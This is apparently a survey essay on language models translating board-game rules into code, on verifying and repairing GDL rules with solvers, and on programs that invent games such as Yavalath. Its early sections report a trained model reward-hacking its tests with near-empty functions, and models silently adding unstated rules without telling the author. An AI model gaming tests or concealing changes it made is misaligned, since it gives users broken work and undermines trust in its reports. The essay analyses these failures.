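In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they trained a small model to write code world models. They trained it on 23 games, first by imitation and then by rewarding programs that passed automatic tests, and tried it on seven others.

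The trained model scored 86 percent on basic checks of the code and 75 percent on checks during random play, but only 14 percent on tests of whether the games followed their rules. The much larger GPT-4o scored 98, 85 and 34 percent. On gin rummy, GPT-4o passed every basic check and 80 percent of the random-play checks, but failed every test of the rules.

The random-play checks require, for example, that a game never crashes and that every unfinished position offers a legal move. A Python version of the faulty Tic-Tac-Toe that always ends in a draw after one move could pass all of these checks. Tests of the rules must therefore describe specific situations and their correct outcomes. In this study, a language model wrote roughly five such tests for each game, and the researchers acknowledge that some may be wrong or miss important cases.

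Training on test results can also teach a model to pass the tests without doing the intended work. The small model often wrote an almost empty function for guessing hidden information, such as one that returned an empty list, so the researchers added a penalty for this. In several programs, the model commented that the function was too difficult and wrote a simplified version. These comments help people who read the code but have no effect on a planner that runs it.

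### Rebuilding a game from its rulebook

Without a complete set of test situations, researchers can still check a translation by making a second one and comparing the two. Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) used this method in *GENSTRAT* on 50 two-player card games they had created for a tournament between language models. A generator assembled each game from modules that contained both code and the corresponding rulebook sentences, so the code and rulebook should have agreed from the start.

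The rulebooks did not always agree with the game software. Checks after the tournament found a bug in the software that had affected about 1 percent of matches. They also found 12 rulebooks that misstated when the software deducts a hidden cost. All 12 contained the same sentence, so one mistake in a reusable part had spread to every game that used it. The mistake did little harm here, because the models chose the same moves when the researchers corrected the sentence.

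In one check, a language model from another family receives only the rulebook and rebuilds the game in code. The software then compares how the rebuilt game and the original behave. To test this check, the researchers changed the rules of ten games, for example by removing a legal move or charging a cost one step late. The comparison flagged 66 of 68 harmful changes and none of the harmless ones, such as new wording.

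It raised 82 alarms on the 50 original games. Most came from mistakes in the rebuilt versions, so people still had to examine the alarms. Two revealed new faults in the rulebooks. One rulebook described a discard pile as face-up although only the player who discarded a card could see it, and another mentioned a "top card" without defining it.

Two translations that agree are more likely to be correct, but they may share a mistake, especially if the rulebook itself is wrong. This matters less than usual in GENSTRAT, because a random generator produced the games and no designer had a different game in mind. When a person writes the rulebook, the program can match it perfectly and still differ from the game that person intended.

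### The missing rules in farmers

In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave four language models the GDL rules of 35 games and asked them to work out positions and legal moves without writing a program. They compared the models' answers with those of an ordinary GDL simulator. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the four, got the next position exactly right 96 percent of the time, the complete list of legal moves 84 percent, and the position after five moves 73 percent.

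One of the games was farmers, in which players buy and grow goods. A person had written the GDL file and apparently forgotten two rules, one for buying and one for growing, that would carry a player's existing goods over to the next position. Without them, a player who holds wheat loses it by buying or growing something else.

The models left the wheat where it was. They computed the next positions as if the file contained the missing rules, and they did not mention adding them. The simulator followed the file, so the researchers counted these answers as wrong.

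That is clearly right given the task, which was to apply the written rules. A player that adds its own rules will plan with goods it no longer has. The game is also playable as written, though it is unusual for buying one kind of goods to mean giving up another. Only common sense suggests that *farmers* wasn't meant to work that way.

Yet the models' version is probably closer to what the author intended. If a friend explained the game and forgot to mention that players keep their wheat, the players would keep it anyway. A translator who restored the two rules would be doing a good job, as long as they told the author.

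The problem is that the models did not say they had made the correction. Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out the two missing rules only when Świechowski and colleagues asked it directly whether the file contained mistakes. A simple precaution is to ask a model what seems to be missing before it simulates or translates the rules, and to let the author decide whether to add it.

It is hard to tell a good correction from a bad one without the author's help. In the game battlebrushes, players may move only in the four main directions, but models sometimes proposed diagonal moves. This too may have looked like a sensible reading of the rules, since many games allow diagonal moves. In two versions of checkers, models kept track of the white squares after the rules had dropped them, which didn't affect play because the pieces move only on black squares.

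### What happens when the names are scrambled

The words in a GDL file may lead a language model to make such additions because, unlike a general game player, it was trained on many other texts about buying and growing. Świechowski and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing the names in the rules, as the organisers of the GDL competitions used to do. The table shows how often each model got the position after five moves exactly right.

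| Names in the rules | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Random strings | 64.3% | 41.1% | 7.9% | 5.9% |
| Numbered terms (term1, term2) | 58.3% | 42.7% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Unrelated dictionary words | 52.3% | 31.3% | 1.4% | 0.1% |

The researchers call the overall drop mild, which is reasonable for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It still solved most of the tasks, so it must have relied largely on the logic of the rules, though the disadvantage of numbered terms grew from about 9 percentage points after one move to 18 after ten. But GPT-OSS 120B lost about four fifths of its successes even in the best case.

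All four models did worse when the names were unrelated dictionary words than when they were random strings, probably because the words' usual meanings conflicted with the rules. For a language model, names are in effect part of the specification. Good names help, but a misleading one can change how the model interprets a logically correct rule. If ordinary ideas about buying and growing led the models to correct farmers, they should do so less often when the names are scrambled.

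Newer models have since overtaken all the models in this experiment, as well as GPT-4o and the small model that Serapio and colleagues trained. In the GENSTRAT tournament, GPT-6 Astra finished first of twelve, Gemini 2.5 Pro seventh and Llama 3.3 70B last. The older models' error rates are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do. But even a perfect translator will produce the wrong game from an incomplete rulebook, unless it guesses the missing rules or a test exposes the gap.

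### Why sampled games miss rare rules

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, examined how often tests on random games would expose such a gap. The experiments used the generalized chess that Lehrach and colleagues invented, which has a five-by-five board and is won by capturing the enemy general. Aguilar Martín added a rule that the player with more pieces wins if both generals are still on the board after 100 moves. In the original game, that would be a draw.

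Random players usually blunder away a general long before then, so the new rule decides only about 2.5 percent of their games, compared with about half of the games of competent players, who survive much longer. A program without the rule will therefore rarely be wrong in the tests but often be wrong in serious play.

The chance that the tests miss the rule is easy to calculate. Let r be the probability that the rule decides a random game. Aguilar Martín calls r the "rarity", although a smaller value means a rarer rule. One random game fails to reveal the rule with probability 1 − r, so N independent games all fail to reveal it with probability (1 − r)^N. The harm to expect from a program that omits the rule is then

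expected harm = play cost × (1 − r)^N,

where the play cost is how much the omission lowers the program's win rate if nobody catches it.

To measure the play cost, Aguilar Martín had a planner without the rule play against a planner with it. The planner without the rule achieved a win rate of 0.404, counting draws as half a win. When both planners had the rule, the rate was 0.495. The play cost is the difference, 0.091, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.065 to 0.117. For 20 and 100 test games, the formula gives

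N = 20: 0.091 × 0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.091 × 0.603 ≈ 0.055

N = 100: 0.091 × 0.975¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.091 × 0.080 ≈ 0.007

The tests miss the rule about 60 percent of the time with 20 games and about 8 percent with 100. Reducing the miss rate below 1 percent takes 182 games. Lehrach and colleagues used only five random games, and with that number the tests would miss the rule 88 percent of the time. Their main protection against omissions was a complete rulebook.

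The expected harm is an average over many possible test samples. Running 100 tests instead of 20 makes a program that omits the rule less likely to pass, but one that does pass still loses the full 0.091.

Aguilar Martín wrote the planner's faulty rules by hand to isolate the effect of the one omission. Programs that a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, wrote from the incomplete rulebook did worse. Nine of the 20 passed all their tests, but the tie-break never came up in those nine programs' test games. Their win rate was 0.345, perhaps because they also had other faults. When the model received the complete rulebook, all 20 programs passed, and their win rate was 0.471.

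These faulty programs were right about more than 98 percent of the positions their planners considered. Their average accuracy hides the problem because the few positions they get wrong decide so many games.

Such gaps do not arise in every game. Aguilar Martín also tried several extra rules in Connect Four, and every one that strongly affected competent play also decided at least 12 percent of random games. Even a small sample of random games would therefore reveal that one of these rules was missing. The risk of overlooking an omission is greatest when good players reach parts of a game that random players almost never see.

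### More examples did not supply the rule

Aguilar Martín tried several ways of showing the language model games in which the missing rule matters, but the model never added the rule. In one attempt, the model received 54 steps from real games that showed the tie-break being applied, plus 12 rounds of correction. The program matched only about 96 percent of the tests, so the error was now detectable, but the rule was still missing. When the rulebook stated the rule, the model wrote it correctly on the first attempt.

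Larger samples did not help. Each run had at least 200 random games available, so the tie-break almost certainly appeared in the data. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini each wrote 20 programs under these conditions, and all 40 lacked the tie-break rule.

Aguilar Martín then found a fault in the experiment. The software had been cutting off its error messages before they showed the correct result, so the models had hardly seen the evidence. Aguilar Martín fixed this and ran the test 12 more times. The messages now showed, for instance, that a player had won a game the program had scored as a draw. All 12 programs still lacked the rule, although nine were right about nearly everything else.

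In a small trial, Claude Sonnet considered the contradictory results but followed the incomplete rulebook over the recorded games, concluding that calling the game a draw "already matched the specification". In the game farmers, by contrast, models departed from the written rules without any evidence.

The two cases may have the same cause, since the models chose the more ordinary rule in both. People normally keep their wheat when they buy something else, and a board game that reaches a move limit normally ends in a draw. If a preference for ordinary rules is the explanation, designers should be most careful about the rules that make their game unusual, because neither common sense nor a few examples will restore them.

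If no recorded game involves the tie-break, no learner could infer the rule from the data, because programs with and without it fit equally well. But if some games do involve it, failing to learn it is a weakness of the particular models. Aguilar Martín tested mainly the GPT-5.4 family, and stronger models may well succeed.

### Beacon and tests on competent play

To show how badly random tests can fail, Aguilar Martín designed a game called Beacon. Two players each have a secret type, 0 or 1, and take turns choosing between two actions. Only one action is safe, and which one depends on the player's type and how many steps that player has taken. A player who chooses the unsafe action loses immediately. After each player has taken eight safe steps, both guess the other's type, and the player with the better guess wins. A safe action reveals the player's type to an attentive opponent, so two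 competent players always guess correctly and draw.

Aguilar Martín wrote a program for Beacon with one deliberate error, which reverses the program's conclusion about the opponent's type in the final round. Two random players have to choose correctly 16 times in a row to reach that round, which happens once in 65,536 games. None of the 2,000 random test games reached it, and the program passed all 8,156 checks. It then lost all 1,200 games against a correct program.

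Here the play cost is exactly 0.5, because the program loses games that should be drawn. The tests miss the error 97 percent of the time, so the expected harm is about 0.485. About 300,000 random games would have found the error with 99 percent probability, which is feasible for such a simple game. But each additional step per player multiplies that number by four, so a game with 20 steps per player would require about five trillion random games.

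Testing on competent play solves the problem with almost no extra work. Aguilar Martín replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a planner that had the correct rules. That game reached the final round, where four checks failed, so the tests rejected the program. A search that explored the deepest positions first also found the error, after 17 positions. Beacon is an easy case for such a search because every unsafe action ends the game, leaving only one path to follow.

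Beacon is artificial and its error was deliberate, so it shows that such a failure is possible but not how common it is. Aguilar Martín showed the same weakness in a simpler experiment, changing Tic-Tac-Toe so that neither player could see the centre square and leaving this rule out of the text. The model's program passed every test of moves and results, but its account of what the players could see was right only 2 percent of the time. Tests that check only moves and results cannot detect this kind of error, however many games they include.

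All of these tests compare the program with a correct version of the game. Aguilar Martín could check all 5,478 positions that can arise in ordinary Tic-Tac-Toe, and found no mistakes that would affect play. Someone who has just invented a game has no correct version to compare with, but they could let a planner play the translated game against itself and watch how the games end. In the generalized chess, they would soon see a draw between a large army and a small one and remember the tie-break. This method can miss errors, because a mistake in the program can also steer the planner away from the positions that would expose it. The inventor can also have a second model rebuild the game from the rulebook, or use a solver to prove certain properties from the rules alone, such as that the game always ends.

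## Proving that rules have the intended properties, and repairing them

Tests on sampled games miss mistakes in positions that the games never reach. A proof can cover every possible position, and it doesn't need a correct version of the game for comparison. The rule writer supplies the rules and a property they should have, and a program tries to prove that the rules guarantee it.

A tool like this would have helped at the 2006 GDL competition, where the organisers used a faulty description of Othello. Haufe, Schiffel and Thielscher, in *Automated Verification of State Sequence Invariants in General Game Playing*, recall that it caused trouble first among the participants and then among the organisers. They illustrate the mistake with Quarto, a game on a four-by-four board in which a player wins by completing a line of pieces that share a feature, such as colour. The game should also end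 when the board is full:

```
terminal <= not open
open     <= true(cell(X,Y,b))
```

An author might try to shorten this to one rule, where `index` lists the row and column numbers:

```
terminal <= not true(cell(X,Y,b)) and index(X) and index(Y)
```

The new rule ends the game as soon as a player places the first piece, although it looks equivalent to the old one. A GDL rule applies if its conditions hold for at least one choice of values for its variables, so a single non-blank cell is enough. The author could have caught this by trying to prove that the game is not over while there is a blank cell and no completed line.

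### Well-formed games

Some properties are desirable in almost any game. GDL competitions normally require games to be well formed, which means that they meet three conditions:

- Playability: every player has a legal move in every position that play can reach before the end.
- Termination: every sequence of legal moves ends the game after finitely many steps.
- Weak winnability: for each player, at least one sequence of legal moves ends with that player receiving 100 points.

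Haufe and colleagues give a very small game that is not playable:

```
role(r)
init(f)
legal(r, a) <= true(f)
```

The player can make move `a` once. No rule carries the fact `f` over to the next position, so the player then has no legal move, although the game isn't over.

Termination fails in a game where a piece starts on the first of three squares in a row, and its owner may move it one square left or right and wins by reaching the third. The owner always has a legal move and can win in two moves, but could also move the piece back and forth between the first two squares forever.

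The example of an unwinnable game in *Repairing General Game Descriptions (extended version)* has one player, who should be able to go left and lose or go right and win. With clearer names, its main rules are:

```
legal(p, left)
next(loss) <= does(p, left)
next(win)  <= does(p, right)
```

The game ends after either result. But no rule makes going right legal, so the player can only lose.

A game is weakly winnable for a player who can win if the other players cooperate, and strongly winnable for a player who can force a win whatever the others do. Tic-Tac-Toe is weakly winnable for both players but strongly winnable for neither.

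These conditions catch some of the faults described earlier. For example, the version of Tic-Tac-Toe that always ends in a draw after one move is not well formed, because neither player can win. But the misprinted version that ignores diagonals is well formed, since both players can still win with rows and columns.

### Writing a property down

Thielscher and Voigt (2010), in *A Temporal Proof System for General Game Playing*, introduced a formal language for such properties, which later researchers call Game Temporal Logic. A formula can refer to the facts of a position, the legal moves, the payoffs and whether the game is over. It combines these with "and", "not" and the operator ○, which means "in the next position". For example, the formula

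true(cell(1,1,x)) → ○ true(cell(1,1,x))

requires an X in the corner to still be there one step later, whatever the players do. A finished game has no next position, so the language counts every statement about one as true. Otherwise this formula would fail whenever a game ended with an X in the corner.

Each formula in Game Temporal Logic covers only a fixed number of steps ahead. Unlike linear temporal logic, the language has no operators for "always" or "eventually". The proof establishes that a formula always holds by showing that it holds in every position that play can reach.

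The language can also express counts, such as "exactly one" or "at most two". Thielscher and Voigt define turn-taking as the property that at most one player has two or more legal moves. This definition works even if the waiting player's empty move isn't named `noop`.

### One proof by hand

In the Tic-Tac-Toe rules, the property that exactly one player has the turn means that exactly one of the facts `control(xplayer)` and `control(oplayer)` holds in every position. The proof is by induction.

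The base case covers the opening position. The rules contain `init(control(xplayer))` but no such fact for O, so by the closed-world assumption only X has the turn.

For the step, suppose that exactly one player has the turn in some position. Two rules determine who has it next:

```
next(control(oplayer)) <= true(control(xplayer))
next(control(xplayer)) <= true(control(oplayer))
```

If X has the turn now, the upper rule gives it to O. The lower rule gives it to X only if O has it now, and O does not. So only O has the turn next. If O has the turn now, the same argument works with the names exchanged.

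The property holds at the start, and every legal move preserves it, so it holds in every position that can arise. The proof doesn't require checking any position after the first. It also doesn't depend on the board, so it would work for a board with a million cells.

Schiffel and Thielscher, in *Automated Theorem Proving for General Game Playing*, automated this kind of proof with Answer Set Programming, a method in which a solver finds every set of facts consistent with given rules. They use the solver to look for a counterexample. For the induction step, the program instructs it to

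1. choose any set of facts as the current position;
2. discard the position unless exactly one player has the turn;
3. give every player one legal move;
4. work out the next position, and discard the result if exactly one player has the turn there.

Any remaining result is a position where the property holds now but can fail after one move. If none remain, the solver has proved the inductive step. The base case uses a similar program that starts from the opening position.

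### False alarms

Schiffel and Thielscher then tried to prove that every cell of the Tic-Tac-Toe board always has exactly one content: an X, an O or a blank. This is true, but the solver found a counterexample to the induction step, a state in which a corner is blank and both players have the turn. Both legally mark the corner, which then contains an X and an O.

No real game can reach that position. The solver considered it because the program allows any combination of facts as the current position. Tic-Tac-Toe has 27 possible facts about cells and two about turns, which gives 2²⁹ (about 537 million) combinations, almost all of them impossible in play. Restricting the solver to reachable positions would avoid the problem, but working out which positions are reachable can require the exhaustive search that the proof was supposed to replace.

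The remedy is to prove properties in a suitable order. Once the solver has a proof that exactly one player has the turn, it can discard every position where both do, and the proof about the cells succeeds. Some properties depend on each other and can only be proved together, which Schiffel and Thielscher's program did not do.

A failed base case is never a false alarm, because every game begins at the opening position. In the dissertation *Automated Theorem Proving for General Game Playing*, which has the same title as the earlier paper, Haufe (2012) proves that false alarms come only from unreachable positions. Each property that the solver proves can rule out some of these positions and so make later results more reliable.

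The original method can accept a false statement about a position where the game is stuck. In the small unplayable game above, no move follows the stuck position, so there is no continuation on which to check a formula about the next step. Haufe and colleagues recommend proving playability first. If that proof fails, they use a modified method that also checks sequences ending in stuck positions, but it is slower and proves less.

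### What the provers managed

Researchers developed these methods mainly for general game players. Proving that a game is turn-taking and zero-sum, for instance, lets a player use a more efficient search. Earlier players inferred such properties from random practice games, and a wrong inference could lead them to ignore a winning move.

Schiffel and Thielscher tried their prover on 12 competition games and stopped it whenever it needed more than a gigabyte of memory. Ten of the games recorded whose turn it was with a `control` fact, and in all ten the solver proved within 0.12 seconds that exactly one player had the turn.

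Properties of the board were much harder to prove. The solver proved that each cell has a single content for only one of the 12 games, and it ran out of memory on five, including checkers and Othello. Adding the property about turns let it complete the proof for three more games. The proof took almost no time for Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect Four but 51 seconds for Knightthrough. The solver also proved that eight of the games were zero-sum.

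Haufe and colleagues tried a faster method, which tests many properties at once, on 19 games. They stopped any attempt that took more than 100 seconds. The table shows how many games had each result for four of the properties.

| Property | Proved | False in the opening position | Undecided | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every player has a legal move until the end | 9 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Players take turns | 16 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
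| The players' final payoffs add up to 100 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Each player has exactly one final payoff | 13 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

"Undecided" means that the solver found a counterexample that might be unreachable. Quarto is playable, but its playability is one of the undecided results. The researchers describe an impossible position in which a player has to place a piece that nobody has selected, and positions like this probably explain the result.

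Most successful proofs took a few seconds or less on a desktop processor of the time. In Quarto, the solver also proved that a piece stays where a player puts it and that a piece taken from the supply never returns.

Checkers remained too difficult for the program in several tests. Four kinds of piece can in principle move from any of 64 squares to any other, which gives 16,384 combinations of piece, start and destination, although only a few hundred are ever legal. Double and triple jumps have even more combinations. The program removes many impossible moves in advance, but it still couldn't determine whether players always have a legal move. It therefore had the most trouble with a game whose moves are complicated, and authors are presumably also most likely to make mistakes in such games.

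### Winning, strategy and knowledge

Weak winnability needs a different method because it requires only one suitable sequence of moves. Haufe uses the solver to search for a win after no moves, then after one, then two, and so on. The first win found is a shortest possible one, and it cannot be a false alarm because it is an actual sequence of play.

This method searched for a win for one player in each of 32 multi-player games, and found one within 100 seconds in 23 of them. It found a five-move win in Tic-Tac-Toe almost immediately, but none in time for checkers, Othello or Quarto. If a game can't be won, the search goes on forever unless the author supplies a maximum length. A timeout is therefore only weak evidence that the rules are faulty.

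None of these methods can prove in general that a player has a winning strategy. A player may have one at the start and lose it through a bad move, so the property does not hold in every position. Ruan, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2009) translated GDL games for a model checker, a program that systematically examines a system's possible states. They expressed the properties to be checked in alternating-time temporal logic, which can describe what a group of players can bring about whatever the others do. An author can use this to check whether X can force a win. But as Haufe points out, the model checker has to analyse the entire state space, which limits it to fairly simple games.

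An author of a game with hidden information may also want to check what the players know. *Automated verification of epistemic properties for general game playing* (Haufe and Thielscher, 2012) extends the inductive proofs to properties about players' knowledge. An author who forgot the `sees` rule for Alice's hand could discover the omission by trying to prove that Alice knows which card she holds.

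Haufe tested the extension on Krieg-Tictactoe, in which players cannot see each other's marks. The solver proved that both players always know their own legal moves. It also found that after five moves, O may not know whether the game is over, because X may have completed a line that O can't see. Whether this is a fault depends on what the designer wanted. The solver also found that in one description of the Monty Hall game, where a contestant chooses among three doors, the contestant doesn't always learn the result. The version used in a competition had changed this.

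### Letting a solver repair the rules

A counterexample shows that something is wrong but not how to fix it. *Repairing General Game Descriptions (extended version)* presents the first automated method for repairing GDL rules. The method takes a faulty description and a list of required properties, and finds the smallest change to the rules that satisfies them all.

The solver may change only the `legal` and `next` rules. It can delete a rule, add or remove conditions, change a rule's conclusion, or write a limited number of new rules. The players, the opening position, the end condition and the goals stay fixed. The researchers argue that changing these would mean designing a different game.

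In the experiments, adding or removing a condition counts as one change, and so does starting a new rule. Deleting a rule counts as one change plus one for each of its conditions. The smallest repair that restores well-formedness in the unwinnable game above is to add `legal(p, right)`, which counts as one change.

Some requirements must hold in every line of play, for example, that the game ends within nine moves. Others are met if at least one line of play has a certain outcome, such as a win for X.

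The main test uses Tic-Tac-Toe. The researchers deleted the rule that returns the turn to X after O has moved, and allowed up to two new rules. In the faulty game, X marks a cell, O marks a cell, and then neither has the turn again. A player without the turn can always play `noop`, so both players pass forever and nobody can win.

The researchers first required only that the game be well formed and last no more than nine moves. The cheapest repair costs 1 and adds a single fact:

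```
next(control(xplayer))
```

X now has the turn in every position after the opening one. Another rule gives O the turn whenever X has just had it, so both players have the turn from the second move on. The solver has changed Tic-Tac-Toe into a game of simultaneous moves. Both players can mark the same cell, so the impossible position from the false alarm can now occur. Yet the game always ends, either player can win it, and neither ever gets stuck.

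The researchers then added a requirement that X must not have the turn at every step after the opening in every line of play. The lowest cost rose to 2, and the original rule was among the cheapest repairs. So was this one:

```
next(control(xplayer)) <= not does(xplayer, mark(1,1))
```

Under this rule, X gets the next turn unless X has just marked the cell in row 1, column 1. If X begins anywhere else, both players move at the same time on the second turn. No designer would write such a rule, but it meets every requirement on the list.

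Finally, the researchers required that exactly one player have the turn in each position, the property proved by hand above. The minimum repair cost was still 2. One of the minimum-cost repairs gives X the turn after X plays `noop`. X plays `noop` only when O has the turn, so this has the same effect as the deleted rule. All the minimum-cost repairs now produced games equivalent to the original, with the same legal moves in each position and the same results from those moves.

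| Requirements | Lowest cost | Time to find one cheapest repair | Time to find them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formedness | 1 | 35 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Well-formedness, and X does not always have the turn | 2 | 51 seconds | 326 seconds |
| Both of these, and exactly one player has the turn | 2 | 122 seconds | 195 seconds |

These times, measured on a laptop, are short enough to be useful, but the example is a very small game with one missing rule, and the researchers expect difficulty with larger games. They plan to test the method on a collection of broken descriptions.

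The difficulty is partly inherent in the problem. The solver has to find a set of changes and check that no line of play would still violate a requirement, and that check is itself hard. Deciding whether a repair exists within a given budget is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. If the requirements are only that certain lines of play exist, one example of each is enough to check a repair, and the problem becomes NP-complete.

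### The properties nobody wrote

The solver did exactly what the researchers asked in all three experiments. The first two repairs were bad because the list of properties didn't yet describe Tic-Tac-Toe. A list of properties is also a specification and, like the rules, can be incomplete.

Well-formedness alone requires very little. The researchers prove that the solver can make almost any game well formed if it may add enough rules. The opening position must not already be final, each player must have at least two possible moves, and for each player some final position must be worth 100 points. For two players, the proof constructs a game in which one of them picks the winner and play ends after a single move. Favoring small repairs normally prevents such drastic changes, but even a small edit can change a game completely, as the first repair of Tic-Tac-Toe did.

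The researchers recognised the simultaneous game as wrong because they already knew Tic-Tac-Toe, and then wrote a property to exclude it. Someone inventing a new game could do the same if they noticed the problem. But authors who forget a rule may also forget the property that would reveal it. Whoever wrote farmers, the trading game in which players lose their wheat when they buy something else, probably took it for granted that players keep what they own. Schiffel and Thielscher explicitly leave to other work the question of which properties are worth proving.

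The other limit is that the method never repairs a wrong objective. Suppose someone requires the misprinted Tic-Tac-Toe to be over whenever X has completed a diagonal. The fault is in the definition of a line, which the solver may not change. It can meet the requirement only by changing the moves so that X never completes a diagonal unless the game ends then for another reason. The resulting game would meet the requirement but still give no reward for a diagonal.

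Keeping the goals fixed prevents the solver from making a game winnable by changing what counts as winning. If it could change the goals, it might repair the unwinnable game by awarding 100 points for a loss. A program that can rewrite the objective therefore needs some other statement of what the author wants.

Defenders of the approach can reply that properties are shorter than rules and easier to judge. Anyone who has played Tic-Tac-Toe can confirm, without reading any GDL, that exactly one player should have the turn. Many properties also apply to a whole class of games, so an author can take them from a standard list, as Haufe and colleagues did when they generated the same kinds of formula for all 19 games. A mistake in the rules goes undetected only if it violates none of the listed properties.

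I find this reply convincing for properties such as turn-taking.

The argument that properties are easier to get right than rules is weaker when the properties must be written as formulas. In tic-tac-toe, the requirement that X must not always have the turn is easy to say in English but awkward to write in Game Temporal Logic. The argument is weaker still for the winning condition, because a property stating that three marks in any row, column or diagonal win the game is about as long as the rules that define a line, and an author could make the same mistake in both. Writing the condition twice still helps if two people do it independently, because a solver can then search for a position where their versions disagree.

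## Programs that invent game rules

A program that invents games worth playing needs some measure of how good a game is. A solver can prove that a game always ends and that either player can win it, but many dull games have these properties too. Cameron Browne, who developed one of the best-known programs of this kind, said in *Brief Interview with Dr Cameron Browne* (Nathan, 2018) that this measure was the biggest technical hurdle. He explained that players can usually say whether they like a game, but not always why.

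Most of these programs repeat a loop:

1. Write new rules, usually by changing or combining existing ones.
2. Discard rules that don't run or that leave players nothing to do.
3. Let game-playing programs play the remaining games.
4. Turn the records of play into a score.
5. Keep the games with the best scores and vary them again.

The formula that produces the score is called the fitness function. The person running the search wants a good game but has no particular one in mind, so the fitness function has to define what "good" means. A search may try thousands of games, and it will keep any bad ones that score well.

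Pell's METAGAME had no such formula and checked only that its random games were basically playable. Hom and Marks later added a test of balance, which Nelson, Togelius and colleagues describe in *Rules and mechanics*. They had a commercial game-playing program play chess variants against itself, and rejected variants in which one side won much more than half the time. Moving first can be a large advantage even when both sides have the same rules. Balance is easy to measure, but it is a weak indicator of quality, since a coin toss is perfectly balanced.

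### Ludi and Yavalath

Browne and Maire's Ludi scored games with a much broader measure. It represented each game as a tree of terms such as `board` and `in-a-row`, in a forerunner of the Ludii language. Ludi started from 79 existing games. To make a new one, it swapped branches between the trees of two games that had scored well and made some random changes. It then played the new game against itself.

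Ludi calculated 57 measurements for each game. Some came from the rules alone, some from the results of the trial games, and some from how the lead changed during play. Browne compared the measurements with people's rankings of a set of test games. None of the measurements based on the rules alone was useful, so Ludi had to play a game to estimate its quality.

Four measurements of the results worked well as a filter, removing games that usually ended in a draw, favoured one player, gave a serious advantage to whoever moved first or second, or were too short or too long. Games that passed went on to subtler measurements such as drama, which is high when the eventual winner spends several moves in a losing position before recovering. But Ludi had to estimate who was ahead at each move, so a wrong estimate could lead it to record a recovery by a player who had been winning all along.

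In a week Ludi evolved 1,389 games, of which 19 were playable. The best known is Yavalath, which two people play by taking turns to place pieces on a hexagonal board. A player wins by making a line of four but loses by making a line of three first. In Ludi's notation, the end condition is one line:

```
(end (All win (in-a-row 4)) (All lose (in-a-row 3)))
```

The losing condition makes the game interesting because it lets players force a win. If White threatens to complete a line of four, Black has to block it. White can choose a threat that Black can only block by completing a line of three, which loses the game.

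The publisher Nestorgames released Yavalath and another Ludi game, Ndengrod, in 2009. Browne (2011) reports in *Yavalath* that by August 2011, users of the website BoardGameGeek had ranked Yavalath 99th among 4,365 abstract games, ahead of backgammon and checkers. The ranking reflects only the opinions of people who had tried the game, and far more people play backgammon, but it is independent evidence that Ludi had invented a game people enjoy.

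Ludi's scores also agreed fairly well with human opinion. Browne's *Evolutionary Game Design* reports that test players ranked Yavalath second among the evolved games and Ludi ranked it fourth. His 2012 award entry with the same title adds that Ndengrod came first on both lists. However, this comparison covers only the few games that survived the filter. Nobody asked people to play the other 1,370, so the rankings can't show whether the filter removed any good ones.

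In 2011 Yavalath's publisher noticed that White can always win by using the first three moves to build a small triangle near the centre. Human players had missed this for years, and Ludi had no realistic chance of finding it, because an exhaustive search would have had to look 13 moves ahead, through more than 10¹⁸ moves. Browne writes that Ludi would have rejected the game as biased if it had found this win.

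Since Yavalath's release, people had been playing it with an extra rule that lets Black take over White's first move by swapping colours, which discourages White from opening too strongly. Ludi's filter was wrong about the game's balance, but a filter with a stronger computer player would have rejected Ludi's most successful game, because it had no way to detect that one extra rule could fix the fault.

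Nelson and colleagues describe Lammothm, a Ludi game that uses the capturing rules of Go. The aim is to connect opposite sides of the board, but pieces can connect diagonally, which nearly ruins the game. Without that one rule, Lammothm would be the same as Gonnect, which they consider one of the best connection games. Ludi's random changes never removed the rule.

### Games that a program can learn

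Browne could fit Ludi's measurements to people's rankings. Togelius and Schmidhuber built a system for simple arcade games in 2008 and based it instead on a theory from psychologists and game designers that much of the fun of a game comes from learning to play it better.

All their games take place on a grid of 15 by 15 squares, with a player and red, blue and green objects. The rules specify how each colour moves and what happens in each kind of collision. For example, when the player touches a blue object, the object might disappear and the player might gain a point. The player wins by reaching a target score within a fixed number of steps.

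To evaluate a game, a learning program tries to improve at it. The game gets a low fitness if a player that moves at random can win, and a high fitness if the learning program can raise its score substantially. This rejects games that can be won by accident and games that players can't get better at.

A game that suits a learning program may not suit a person, though the method assumes it will. Suppose a game has invisible traps in the same places every time, and the only way to win is to memorise a safe route. A random player almost always fails and a learning program steadily improves, so the game could score very well, but a person might give up before learning the route. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber later rejected improvement as a measure of a player's intelligence because it favours players that start badly. Improvement has a similar weakness as a measure of a game's quality, since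 rules that are obscure at first leave more room to improve.

Angelina, a series of programs by Cook and Colton, invented new abilities for the player and tested them more strictly. One version started with a level that couldn't be finished because a wall was too high to jump over. It then changed one variable in the game's code, such as the direction of gravity, and searched for a way to the exit. If it found one, the new ability must have made the level possible to finish.

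This test finds useful abilities, including some surprising ones. Angelina invented a short-range teleport and found that a player could climb walls with it by teleporting into a wall, jumping, and teleporting back in. But a useful ability isn't necessarily good for the game. Nelson and colleagues point out that an ability to teleport straight to the exit would be extremely useful but would make the rest of the game pointless.

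A designer can also generate games without scoring them. *Variations Forever*, another system that Nelson and colleagues describe, uses Answer Set Programming to find rules that meet a designer's conditions. One condition might be that the player can win by pushing a red object onto a yellow one. The player then gets a random game from those that qualify. The designer has to decide which conditions make a game worthwhile, but can see exactly what those conditions require.

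### Games that reward skill

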